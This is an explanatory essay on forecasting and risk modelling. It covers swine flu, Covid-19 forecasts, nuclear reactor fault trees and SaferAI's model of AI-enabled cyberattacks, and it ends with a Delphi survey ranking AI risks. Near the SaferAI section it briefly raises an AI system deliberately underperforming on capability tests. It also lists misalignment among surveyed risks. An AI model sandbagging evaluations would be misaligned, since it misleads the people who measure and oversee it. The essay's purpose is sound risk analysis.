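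Some of the scientists involved later gave anonymous probability estimates for an academic study. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. The programme's budget was about 2% of that sum, so by the cost-loss rule a perfect safeguard would have been worth buying at almost any of the probabilities that committee members privately gave. However, vaccination protects only those who accept it. Assuming a 10% chance of an epidemic, Schoenbaum and colleagues found that offering the vaccine to everyone would not bring the largest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over was worth its cost if more than 59% accepted. A Gallup poll published a month earlier had found that 53% of Americans intended to be vaccinated.

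The programme was already late. Single doses had worked poorly in children, and manufacturers had refused to bottle the vaccine until the government accepted legal liability for injuries. Vaccination began on 1 October instead of in July, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December. During that time, doctors found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

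In November, doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, in people who had recently been vaccinated. Early estimates put the risk at about one in 105,000 among vaccinated people, 11 times the rate in others, and the risk of death at one in two million. For 40 million people, that means roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. Sencer and Millar argue that the benefits of vaccination would have far outweighed this risk if swine flu had been spreading. They are probably right, but there was no epidemic, so vaccination brought no benefit to justify the risk.

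### Making the vaccine without giving it

Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that the government should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to give it. The egg deadline applied only to production. Ford could have bought the vaccine in March, prepared the clinics and announced that injections would start if a second outbreak reached a stated size.

Experts raised this idea at the time. At the meeting on 10 March, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would lead the government to store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him. In April, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva recommended stockpiling. Britain built a small stockpile and planned to vaccinate only high-risk groups.

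Sencer replied that a stockpile would be too slow. A person needs about two weeks to develop immunity after an injection, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country in days. CDC staff expected a pandemic strain to become widespread in less than two months and a vaccination campaign to take two or three months. Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination decades later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

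Alexander thought that an early wave would still leave time to protect people from later ones, and that the public would cooperate quickly once the danger was visible. One state health commissioner claimed he could have vaccinated everyone within reach in six weeks. The programme's pace gives Sencer's worry some support. In a good week in November, clinics vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that rate, vaccinating 200 million would have taken 31 weeks. But there was no epidemic to bring people in, so the figure doesn't show how fast the clinics could have gone in an emergency.

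A version of the cost-loss rule shows what the dispute turned on. Suppose the vaccine already exists. Giving it at once causes harm G through side effects. Waiting causes that harm only if the pandemic comes, which has probability p, but the delay then costs a further D. Giving it at once is better when G < p(G + D), or

p > G/(G + D).

If G is the 20 deaths estimated above and p is 10%, immediate vaccination saves lives as long as a delay would kill more than 180 of those 40 million people. In a serious pandemic, a delay could easily kill that many. If p is 0.1%, the delay would have to kill about 20,000.

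The experts' odds in March could therefore have justified giving the vaccine at once, if it had been ready. But injections began in October, after a Southern Hemisphere winter without an outbreak, and nobody had estimated the probability again. Officials also did not know how large G was, which was a reason to be careful with a vaccine for 200 million people. Given what they knew, officials were sensible to buy the vaccine in March as a precaution, but it was too early to promise it to everyone.

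Sencer and Millar, who helped run the programme, still think it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. However, they accept that the decision to begin vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate, and that the programme was harder to stop because it was a presidential initiative.

Waiting would have saved little money, because the vaccine made up $100 million of Sencer's $134 million estimate. It would mainly have reduced injuries and damage to the CDC's credibility. An AI developer could likewise build and test a safeguard early, then switch it on only when agreed evidence appears. This works only if the safeguard takes effect faster than the danger spreads.

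### Combining forecasts of Covid-19

In April 2020, the CDC and a group of researchers began collecting forecasts of Covid-19 deaths from universities, companies and government laboratories through the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. They added case forecasts in July. For each place and week, a team gave seven possible case numbers. It thought there was a 2.5% chance that cases would fall below the lowest number and a 2.5% chance that they would exceed the highest. The range between them is a 95% prediction interval, which should contain the outcome 95% of the time.

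The Hub then took the median of all the teams' numbers at each level. An invented example with three models and three of the seven levels shows the result, in thousands of weekly cases:

| | 2.5% level | 50% level | 97.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Model B | 90 | 130 | 180 |
| Model C | 60 | 90 | 200 |
| Combined forecast | 80 | 100 | 180 |

In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) compared 9.7 million of these case forecasts, made one to four weeks ahead, with a "no change" baseline. The baseline used the latest week's cases as its central estimate for each of the next four weeks and based its intervals on past changes in cases. Only seven of 22 teams' models beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. The Hub's combined forecast beat it at both levels.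 Comparison with a "no change" baseline is equally useful for testing forecasts of AI progress.

The comparison used a score that rewards narrow intervals but penalises those that miss the outcome. For a 95% interval, the score is the width of the interval plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a range of 90 to 110 and another gives 60 to 140. If the outcome is 105, the first scores 20 and the second 80. If it is 130, the first scores 20 + 40 × 20 = 820 and the second still scores 80. The full measure combines the scores for several intervals with the error of the central estimate.

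The baseline always predicted no change in cases, but it outperformed most teams' models while cases were rising or falling because its prediction intervals were wider. The teams generally predicted too few cases as cases rose and too many as they fell. Their forecasts of an increase were most common for weeks when cases were at their peak.

The combined forecast was overconfident too. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, its 95% intervals for states and territories contained the outcome less than half the time, even one week ahead. The same thing happened in later surges, and in December 2021 the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts. In the last set, published as the Omicron variant was spreading, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon from one to four weeks ahead.

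One team's model did better than the combined forecast, and its 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so its record doesn't include the Delta and Omicron waves, two of the hardest periods to forecast.

European forecasters had similar trouble. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* found that both volunteers and models overshot the peak of July 2021. Both were also overconfident, as their 90% intervals contained the outcome only 62% to 69% of the time.

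Forecasts of deaths were more reliable. Lopez and colleagues note that most American teams beat the baseline on deaths, and that the combined forecast's intervals contained more of the outcomes. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that several models beat a simple baseline on deaths up to four weeks ahead, but beat it on cases only over shorter periods. Deaths are easier to predict because people usually test positive some time before they die, so reported cases give forecasters an early signal, and no equally dependable signal comes before cases. But death forecasts come later in an epidemic, so they are less useful to officials who want to slow the spread.

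### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Unlike a flood warning, an epidemic warning can change the event it predicts. If forecasters predict a surge and people stay at home, the surge may not come. The forecast is then self-defeating, and a useful warning will look like a mistake. Only three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues examined assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period.

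Such reactions are a problem for the Brier score, which rewards honesty as long as the forecast does not affect the probability of the event. Suppose a hospital surge has a 90% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and that publishing a probability q makes people more careful, which reduces the chance to 0.9 − 0.8q.

| Published probability | Actual chance of a surge | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
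| 20% | 74% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 18% | 0.67 |

The forecaster gets the best Brier score by publishing 50%, the only figure that is still correct after people react to it. The 90% warning gets the worst score but makes a surge least likely. A health agency that chose forecasters by Brier score alone could get less effective warnings.

A forecaster can be both honest and useful by publishing a conditional forecast, such as a 90% chance of a surge if people do not change their behaviour. This tells officials what they need to know, but if people do change their behaviour, the condition fails and nobody can score the forecast.

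It also gives poor forecasters an excuse, since anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it. We can check this claim by asking whether people reacted early enough, and on a large enough scale, to prevent the disaster. The swine flu forecast can't be defended this way, because the virus was no longer being detected by March, seven months before the first injections, and countries without mass vaccination had no epidemic either.

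The Covid-19 record is harder to interpret. When forecasts overshot a peak, people may have heeded the warning and become more cautious, or the models may have extended a rising trend for too long. The accuracy scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations. But forecasts were far too low when Omicron arrived, and greater caution cannot explain that error.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by also predicting something that the warning is unlikely to affect, such as whether a new variant spreads faster than the old one. For cyberattacks, they could predict when a new attack tool will become available as well as how many attacks will succeed. Companies that heed the warning may reduce the number of successful attacks, but they will have less influence on when the tool appears.

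## Accident models for nuclear reactors and for AI-enabled cyberattacks

American nuclear engineers had no past case of a core melt, the accident they feared most, whereas the officials who faced swine flu in 1976 had three earlier pandemics to reason from. In a core melt, a reactor's uranium fuel overheats until it melts and can release large amounts of radioactivity. By 1975, commercial reactors in the United States had completed about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a core melt. That record was too short to show that the risk was small. Even if the true risk had been 1.5% per reactor-year, the chance of seeing no melt in 200 reactor-years would have been about 5%. At that risk, the 100 reactors that planners expected by 1980 would have more than one melt a year on average.

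Engineers got around this problem by splitting the accident into steps. Reactors rarely melt down, but pumps, valves and power supplies fail often enough for analysts to estimate how often each part fails. They can then work out how often those failures would combine to cause an accident. Researchers have recently used this method to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks.

### Event trees and fault trees

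An event tree starts from something going wrong and branches forwards according to whether each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of a safeguard and works back to its possible causes. If several causes must occur together, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. If any one cause is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate and subtracts the probability that none occurs from 1. For example, two independent causes with probabilities of 10% and 20% give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%.

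In a hypothetical reactor, a main cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. If emergency cooling then fails, the core melts. If the sealed containment building around the reactor also fails, which happens one time in ten, radioactivity escapes. The reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and each fails one time in 100. The event tree branches on whether the cooling works and then on whether the containment holds. The cooling fails only if both pumps fail, so a fault tree with a single AND gate gives the probability of that failure. If the pumps fail independently, the probability is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

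Two pumps in the same building often don't fail independently. A flood, a power cut or a maintenance error can stop both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose each pump fails with probability 0.01, and a tenth of its failures come from such a cause. A common cause then stops both pumps with probability 0.001. Each pump also fails for its own reasons with probability 0.009, so the probability that both do is 0.009², or 0.000081. The total probability of losing both pumps is about 0.00108, almost eleven times the 0.0001 it would be if they failed independently.

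| | Both pumps fail when needed | Core melts, per reactor-year | Radioactivity escapes, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pump failures are independent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| A tenth of pump failures have a common cause | 1 in 925 | 1 in 925,000 | 1 in 9.25 million |

The mistake can also lead a planner to choose the wrong safeguard. If pump failures were independent, a third pump would make a cooling failure 100 times less likely. If a tenth of pump failures come from a cause that stops all three pumps, the third pump reduces that likelihood by only about 7%. Giving the existing pumps separate power supplies might well reduce it more.

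### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents to help Congress decide whether to extend a law on nuclear liability. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study. About 60 people worked on it over three years, and it cost about $4 million. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400).

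Rasmussen's team used event trees to follow what could happen after something went wrong, and fault trees to estimate how often the safety systems would fail. The team found two main routes to a core melt. One is a loss-of-coolant accident, in which water escapes through a break and the emergency cooling fails to replace it. The other starts with a transient, which is any disturbance that requires the reactor to shut down. Radioactive material in the fuel continues to give off heat after shutdown, so the core can still melt if the systems that remove this heat fail. The team estimated that a reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 years.

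The executive summary estimated that air crashes, fires, dam failures and other non-nuclear accidents were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people than accidents at 100 reactors. It put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, compared with one in two million for lightning and one in 4,000 for road accidents. It said the reactor probabilities might be five times too high or too low. The main comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident. The summary discussed later cancers separately and predicted that they would be hard to detect among the normal number of cases.

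### The Lewis review

The summary troubled Morris Udall, a congressman who chaired a committee on energy, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked seven specialists to review the study. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). They were certain that the range of error around it was too narrow but could not say by how much.

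Some of the study's errors made reactors look too safe. The reviewers thought it had handled common-cause failures inadequately, and they did not accept that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Rasmussen's team also made reactors look too dangerous by often choosing cautious values for uncertain quantities, as regulators do, and by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama illustrates both problems. It burned the cables of several safety systems at once, but the operators found another way to cool the reactor.

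Nobody can prove that a tree contains every route to an accident, so the reviewers asked only for reasonable assurance that the missing routes were minor. They also complained that outsiders could not check the study's calculations because it was so hard to follow, and that Rasmussen's team had ignored or evaded some valid criticism. The executive summary, which the public and policymakers read far more than the rest, described the contents poorly and did not emphasise the uncertainty enough.

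Even so, Lewis and colleagues considered the method sound and urged the commission to use it more. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that the risk of a core melt was far below the upper limit set by experience. That limit was about 1.5% per reactor-year in 1975, and WASH-1400's estimate was 300 times lower. The electricity industry's research institute had also examined the study, and *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* was more favourable, concluding that WASH-1400 had most likely overstated the risk and could have understated it by a factor of four at most.

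The commission accepted the reviewers' findings on 18 January 1979, in a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. However, it supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a decision. They could estimate the absolute probability that part of a plant would fail only if they had enough data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis.

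Some people took this for a complete rejection. Nine days later, Science News published *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979). In a summary of its reply to one critic, released decades later, the commission insisted that it had not withdrawn its support for WASH-1400 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2024).

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the statement, on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had closed. They thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

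This accident combined a transient, a small loss of coolant and human error, all of which WASH-1400 had identified as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had warned that the commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. WASH-1400 had therefore ranked the dangers fairly well, but regulators had not acted on the ranking.

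The study had covered operators' behaviour less well. It mainly counted failures to take a necessary action, and it did not properly cover a crew that throttled back working equipment because it had misunderstood the accident. Rasmussen's team had also examined only two plants in detail, neither of the same design as Three Mile Island, and had applied the results to all 100 plants.

The March 1979 accident is good evidence that the estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years was too low, though one accident cannot establish the true rate. American reactors had by then completed roughly 400 reactor-years, so the estimate implied about a 2% chance of at least one melt by that date. A rate of one in 2,000 would have implied a chance of about 18%, making the accident some nine times more likely. The accident is weaker evidence about the predicted deaths, because the containment building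 held and little radioactivity escaped.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the method and improved it in a successor study, NUREG-1150. In June 1989 it set up a committee of American and foreign experts to review the study. Today the commission uses accident models mostly to judge changes and set priorities. When a company wants to change its plant, it can calculate how much the change would raise the yearly probability of core damage. Under guidance that dates from 1998, the commission generally considers increases of up to one in a million. It can consider increases of up to one in 100,000 if the plant's total probability of core damage stays below about one in 10,000 a year. Staff also check that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and several layers of protection in case the model is wrong.

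### From benchmark scores to cyberattack damage

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and their colleagues at SaferAI, an AI safety research organisation, adapted the reactor engineers' approach to link an AI model's test scores to the harm that could follow. They worked with outside specialists to apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

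They first chose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. Their categories allowed 560 combinations, too many to study, so they favoured attacks that had been common and that AI seemed likely to help. The nine scenarios they chose range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a leading state stealing secrets. This selection could easily miss an entirely new kind of attack, just as a fault tree can omit a route to an accident.

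For each scenario, the expected damage per year is the product of four factors:

damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

As a made-up example, if 100 groups each made 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeeded, and each success caused $200,000 of damage, the total damage would be $20 million a year. AI could raise any of these four factors.

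An attack's chance of success depends on several stages, such as entering a network, running malicious software, reaching other machines and doing the damage. SaferAI took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' behaviour into 14 types. The attacker must complete every stage in the scenario, so the analysts asked for the probability of each stage assuming the previous one had succeeded, then multiplied the probabilities. If an attack has four stages with a 50% chance each, it succeeds about 6% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 75%, it succeeds about 32% of the time. A modest improvement at every stage can therefore raise the chance of success more than a large improvement at one stage.

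SaferAI next estimated a baseline, the damage that attackers would cause without useful help from AI. It used police and government figures, security companies' reports and past cases, and a specialist reviewed each scenario. To test the review, the analysts falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person. The data are also poor, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often hide successful attacks.

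To connect the risk model to AI, SaferAI used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles and lists the fastest human team's time for each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws, which an AI system has to find, exploit or repair. For each factor, the analysts selected five tasks of increasing difficulty from one benchmark. For each task, they asked what the factor's value would be if that were the hardest task an AI model could solve more than nine times out of ten. With the answers, an analyst can test a new AI model and read off its expected effect on each factor.

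This link is weak for some scenarios. SaferAI estimates that 2025 AI systems have their largest effect on fraudulent emails, which depend on deception, but neither benchmark tests whether an AI system can deceive people.

### Experts and AI models as estimators

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock and steal a company's data and demand payment. There were ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to consider 50 cases. For each case they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters and made a second set of estimates.

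The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI model became more capable. This is partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, are not capped at 100%. Some answers looked careless. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same value for all five levels of difficulty. Experts whose views differ from everyone else's have reason to give wider ranges, but some hardly did. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

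For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate AI's effect. The model answered each question in the roles of five cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the model's probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6% on average and by at most 15%, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

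Such gaps grow when the factors are multiplied. If an estimator put the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack all 70% too low, the result would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the correct total. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large as the AI model's. Nobody knows which was more accurate, because there is no record of actual damage at each level of AI capability.

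The AI model's answers also varied less than the humans' answers. This is a weak reason for confidence, because five roles played by one AI model are like five pumps on the same power supply. If the model has a mistaken belief about ransomware, the mistake can affect all five answers. Murray and colleagues also found that the model's estimates based on Cybench and BountyBench were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. The model was consistent across the two benchmarks, but both sets of estimates could still be wrong.

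AI estimates may still be useful because they require much less expert time. A single scenario can take a human expert up to a month of part-time work. An AI model can redo all the estimates whenever the data change, and human experts can concentrate on the factors that affect the result most.

### Simulation and results

SaferAI combined the estimates by simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the total damage. Many runs together produce a range of possible totals. Drawing every value in a run from the same expert avoids mixing a pessimist's high estimates with an optimist's low ones.

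For quantities, the analysts fitted a curve with a smallest possible value a, a most likely value m and a largest possible value b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. If a is 10, m is 20 and b is 90, the mean is 30, well above the most likely value. The human experts' results for ransomware were skewed in this way, with a mean higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated totals because a small number of very high totals raised it substantially.

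The analysts compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The lower level matched the best benchmark results in October 2025, when the leading systems solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. AI systems have improved since then. The higher level represented a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

With AI at the 2025 level, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with the hypothetical system, and the range of possible totals generally widened. No single factor caused most of the increase across the scenarios. Neither amateur nor skilled attackers consistently gained more from AI.

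In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI at the 2025 level appeared to reduce the damage. The AI model's explanation was that immature tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the reduction came from how uncertainty was expressed in its estimates. The curve above, for example, has a mean of 30. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at 20 but gives a range of 15 to 25, the mean falls by a third, to 20. A defender who took the result at face value might wrongly conclude that AI had made these attacks less dangerous.

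SaferAI also simplified its model by assuming that every attacker could use the AI system without effective restrictions and that defenders would not improve their methods. These assumptions raise its estimates of total damage, but not modeling very rare and expensive attacks separately lowers them.

The model also doesn't directly link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although more people will probably try an attack that works more often. Suppose there are either 100 attackers who each have a 5% chance of success or 300 who each have a 15% chance, with both cases equally likely and one attempt per attacker. The expected number of successes is the average of 5 and 45, which is 25. Multiplying the average number of attackers (200) by the average chance of success (10%) gives only 20.

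If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system deliberately performs badly, the estimates based on its score will be too low in every scenario. SaferAI therefore cannot say whether its totals are too high or too low overall, and it advises against using the exact figures in decisions. The Lewis group likewise could not tell whether the estimates in WASH-1400 were too high or too low.

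### Open problems

Regulators have started to ask for this kind of analysis, but there is no agreed way to do it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list what remains unresolved. It takes WASH-1400 as a model, but notes that engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, while general-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings. The paper groups the problems into five areas, and the cyberattack work has examples of each.

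| Area | Open problem | Example from the cyberattack work |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Which data to use, how to connect the parts, and when to use several risk models | Each factor depends on only one benchmark |
| Scope and detail | How many risks to cover and how finely to divide them | SaferAI studied nine of 560 combinations |
| Evidence | How to turn test results and expert judgment into probabilities | Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario |
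| Validation and updating | How to check a risk model and keep track of its assumptions | No record links benchmark scores to actual damage |
| Governance | Who should build, check and oversee risk models | SaferAI chose the scenarios and arranged the reviews itself |

Dividing an attack into smaller steps makes each step easier to match with a benchmark and shows defenders where the attack is most likely to fail. But two experts estimating narrow steps may imagine different attacks, and multiplying their estimates can then give a probability for an attack that neither had in mind. A broad question, such as whether a state's hackers will get into a network at all, avoids this problem but reveals less about what to defend.

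Validation is probably the most important problem, because without it nobody can tell whether a change to a risk model has improved it. Murray and colleagues propose predicting the results of uplift studies before researchers run them, and checking predictions against security companies' records. One of their models predicts that ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and this rise should be large enough to notice. It would still be hard to prove that AI caused it, because AI systems and criminals' methods change at the same time. But evidence could show the prediction to be wrong, which is an advantage over estimates of extinction risk from AI that critics say have no model behind them.

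### Comparing safeguards instead of stating absolute risk

SaferAI thinks its results are already useful for setting priorities. A comparison can be more reliable than the totals it uses, because an error that scales both totals equally doesn't change which is larger. Suppose one safeguard halves attackers' chance of success, leaving 50% of the expected damage, and another reduces the damage per attack by 30%, leaving 70%. If there are ten times as many attackers as estimated, both totals are ten times too low, but the first safeguard is still better if the two cost the same.

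This works only for errors that affect both options equally. In the reactor example, the analyst who ignored common causes greatly overestimated the value of a third pump, and so would also have misjudged how it compared with separate power supplies. A company could make the same mistake by adding a second AI filter from the same supplier. If the same trick defeats both filters, the second adds much less protection than analysts would calculate by multiplying the two failure probabilities. Analysts should therefore check whether one event could defeat several safeguards before comparing them.

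Comparisons also do not show whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Both the cost-loss rule and a legal limit on risk require the actual probability of harm. Murray and colleagues point to American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft makers can support such a figure with records of how often components fail over many flights, but there is no comparable record for AI-enabled attacks. Until there is, regulators could follow the rule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave its staff in 1979 and use the estimates to compare options, but not as the main basis for a decision.

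## Ranking AI risks with a panel of 272 experts

A government deciding where to spend first has to compare cyberattacks with job losses, disinformation and many other AI risks. Modelling them all in as much detail as SaferAI's cyberattack scenarios would take years. Saeri, Graham and colleagues took a quicker approach in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asking 272 experts how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to cause different levels of harm between 2025 and 2030.

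### How the panel worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, a form of expert elicitation in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Before each new round, the experts see the spread of answers and the reasons for them. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and reading the reasons can clear up misunderstandings about a question. But the experts also see what the majority thinks, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than agreement among people who answered independently.

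The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Panellists came from 37 countries and had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. The researchers emailed experts, asked them to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let people volunteer through a public form. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could count, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

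The 24 risk domains came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. The domains include fraud, discrimination, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the domains they knew, so the number of possible raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each domain, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. Level 3, "substantial", meant 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. Level 4, "severe", went up to a million deaths or $10 billion. Level 5, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable harm that is harder to count, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no further safeguards against AI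 risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

### What the experts expected

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains. These are the five domains with the highest average severity:

| Domain | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
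|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Five domains stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No domain fell below 5%.

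The experts considered AI users and the people affected by AI decisions the most vulnerable, and companies that supply computing power and data the least vulnerable. Among industries, they thought information, finance and national security were the most exposed. They assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. One dissenter assigned more of it to users, arguing that knife makers would sell only blunt knives if they were held responsible for every stabbing. Unlike the experts' probabilities, these ratings of responsibility are not forecasts, because no future event could prove them wrong.

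### How far to trust the numbers

The probabilities depend heavily on the threshold the researchers set for a catastrophe. In their pilot, the threshold was $10 billion in losses. According to estimates they cite, some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year, so the correct probability for those risks might have been close to 100%. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion, which left no severity level for a loss of $50 billion.

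Experts can still interpret the new threshold differently. One panellist doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, which counts as a catastrophe only if the expert adds the years together. Another asked whether to measure the harm against a world without AI. For example, a biased formula for kidney function may prevent some patients from getting a transplant, but the alternative may be an expensive test that their insurance doesn't cover.

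The scale also treats a loss of $100 billion as equal to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. American regulators typically value preventing a death at several million dollars, so by their standards the financial threshold is far too low. Readers who take "catastrophic" to mean a million deaths will therefore misread the results. Forecasting tournaments that counted only much deadlier events produced probabilities well below 1% for 2030.

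Some domains overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and a race between developers causes harm mostly by making other risks worse. Experts handled these overlaps differently. One gave lack of transparency only a small chance of causing harm because they assigned its consequences to other domains, while another attributed deaths from misdiagnosis to it.

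This makes it impossible to work out the total risk from the separate figures. If 18 domains each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the figures all referred to the same few catastrophes, the total risk could be little more than 21.5%, the highest single figure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall probability.

The choice of panel probably pushed the figures up. People who agree to a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who ignore it, and the panellists selected their own domains, where they may be most worried. They didn't need a forecasting record to take part, and in earlier long-range tournaments, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. The intervals in the table don't account for any of this. They show how much the average might change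 with another draw of similar experts, but not whether such experts tend to be right. The averages are means, so a few very alarmed experts can raise them considerably, and the panel disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe.

A different group of experts rated each domain, and some groups may have exaggerated more than others, which could distort the ranking. It would be unaffected if every group had exaggerated in the same proportion. The leading domains are also almost tied, with average severities between 3.44 and 3.49.

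Average severity can also hide large differences. One panellist gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm (level 3) and a 30% chance of severe harm (level 4), for an average of 3.3. An expert who gave 57% to minor harm (level 2) and 43% to catastrophe (level 5) would have about the same average, but would have reason to prepare very differently. If we rank risks by the chance of catastrophe, AI misalignment (systems acting against human goals), at about 17%, moves ahead of false information. With pragmatic mitigations, competitive dynamics falls below environmental harm.

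The researchers also asked all the experts which three risks worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%, power centralisation came second, and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth. Overreliance on AI came eighth, though it ranked only 20th by severity. The study therefore reasonably supports putting weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation in a leading group, but not ranking them within it. It also can't show where money would do the most good, because the cost-loss rule requires the cost and effectiveness of a particular safeguard, and each expert could have understood "pragmatic mitigations" differently.

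### Projecting the number of reported incidents

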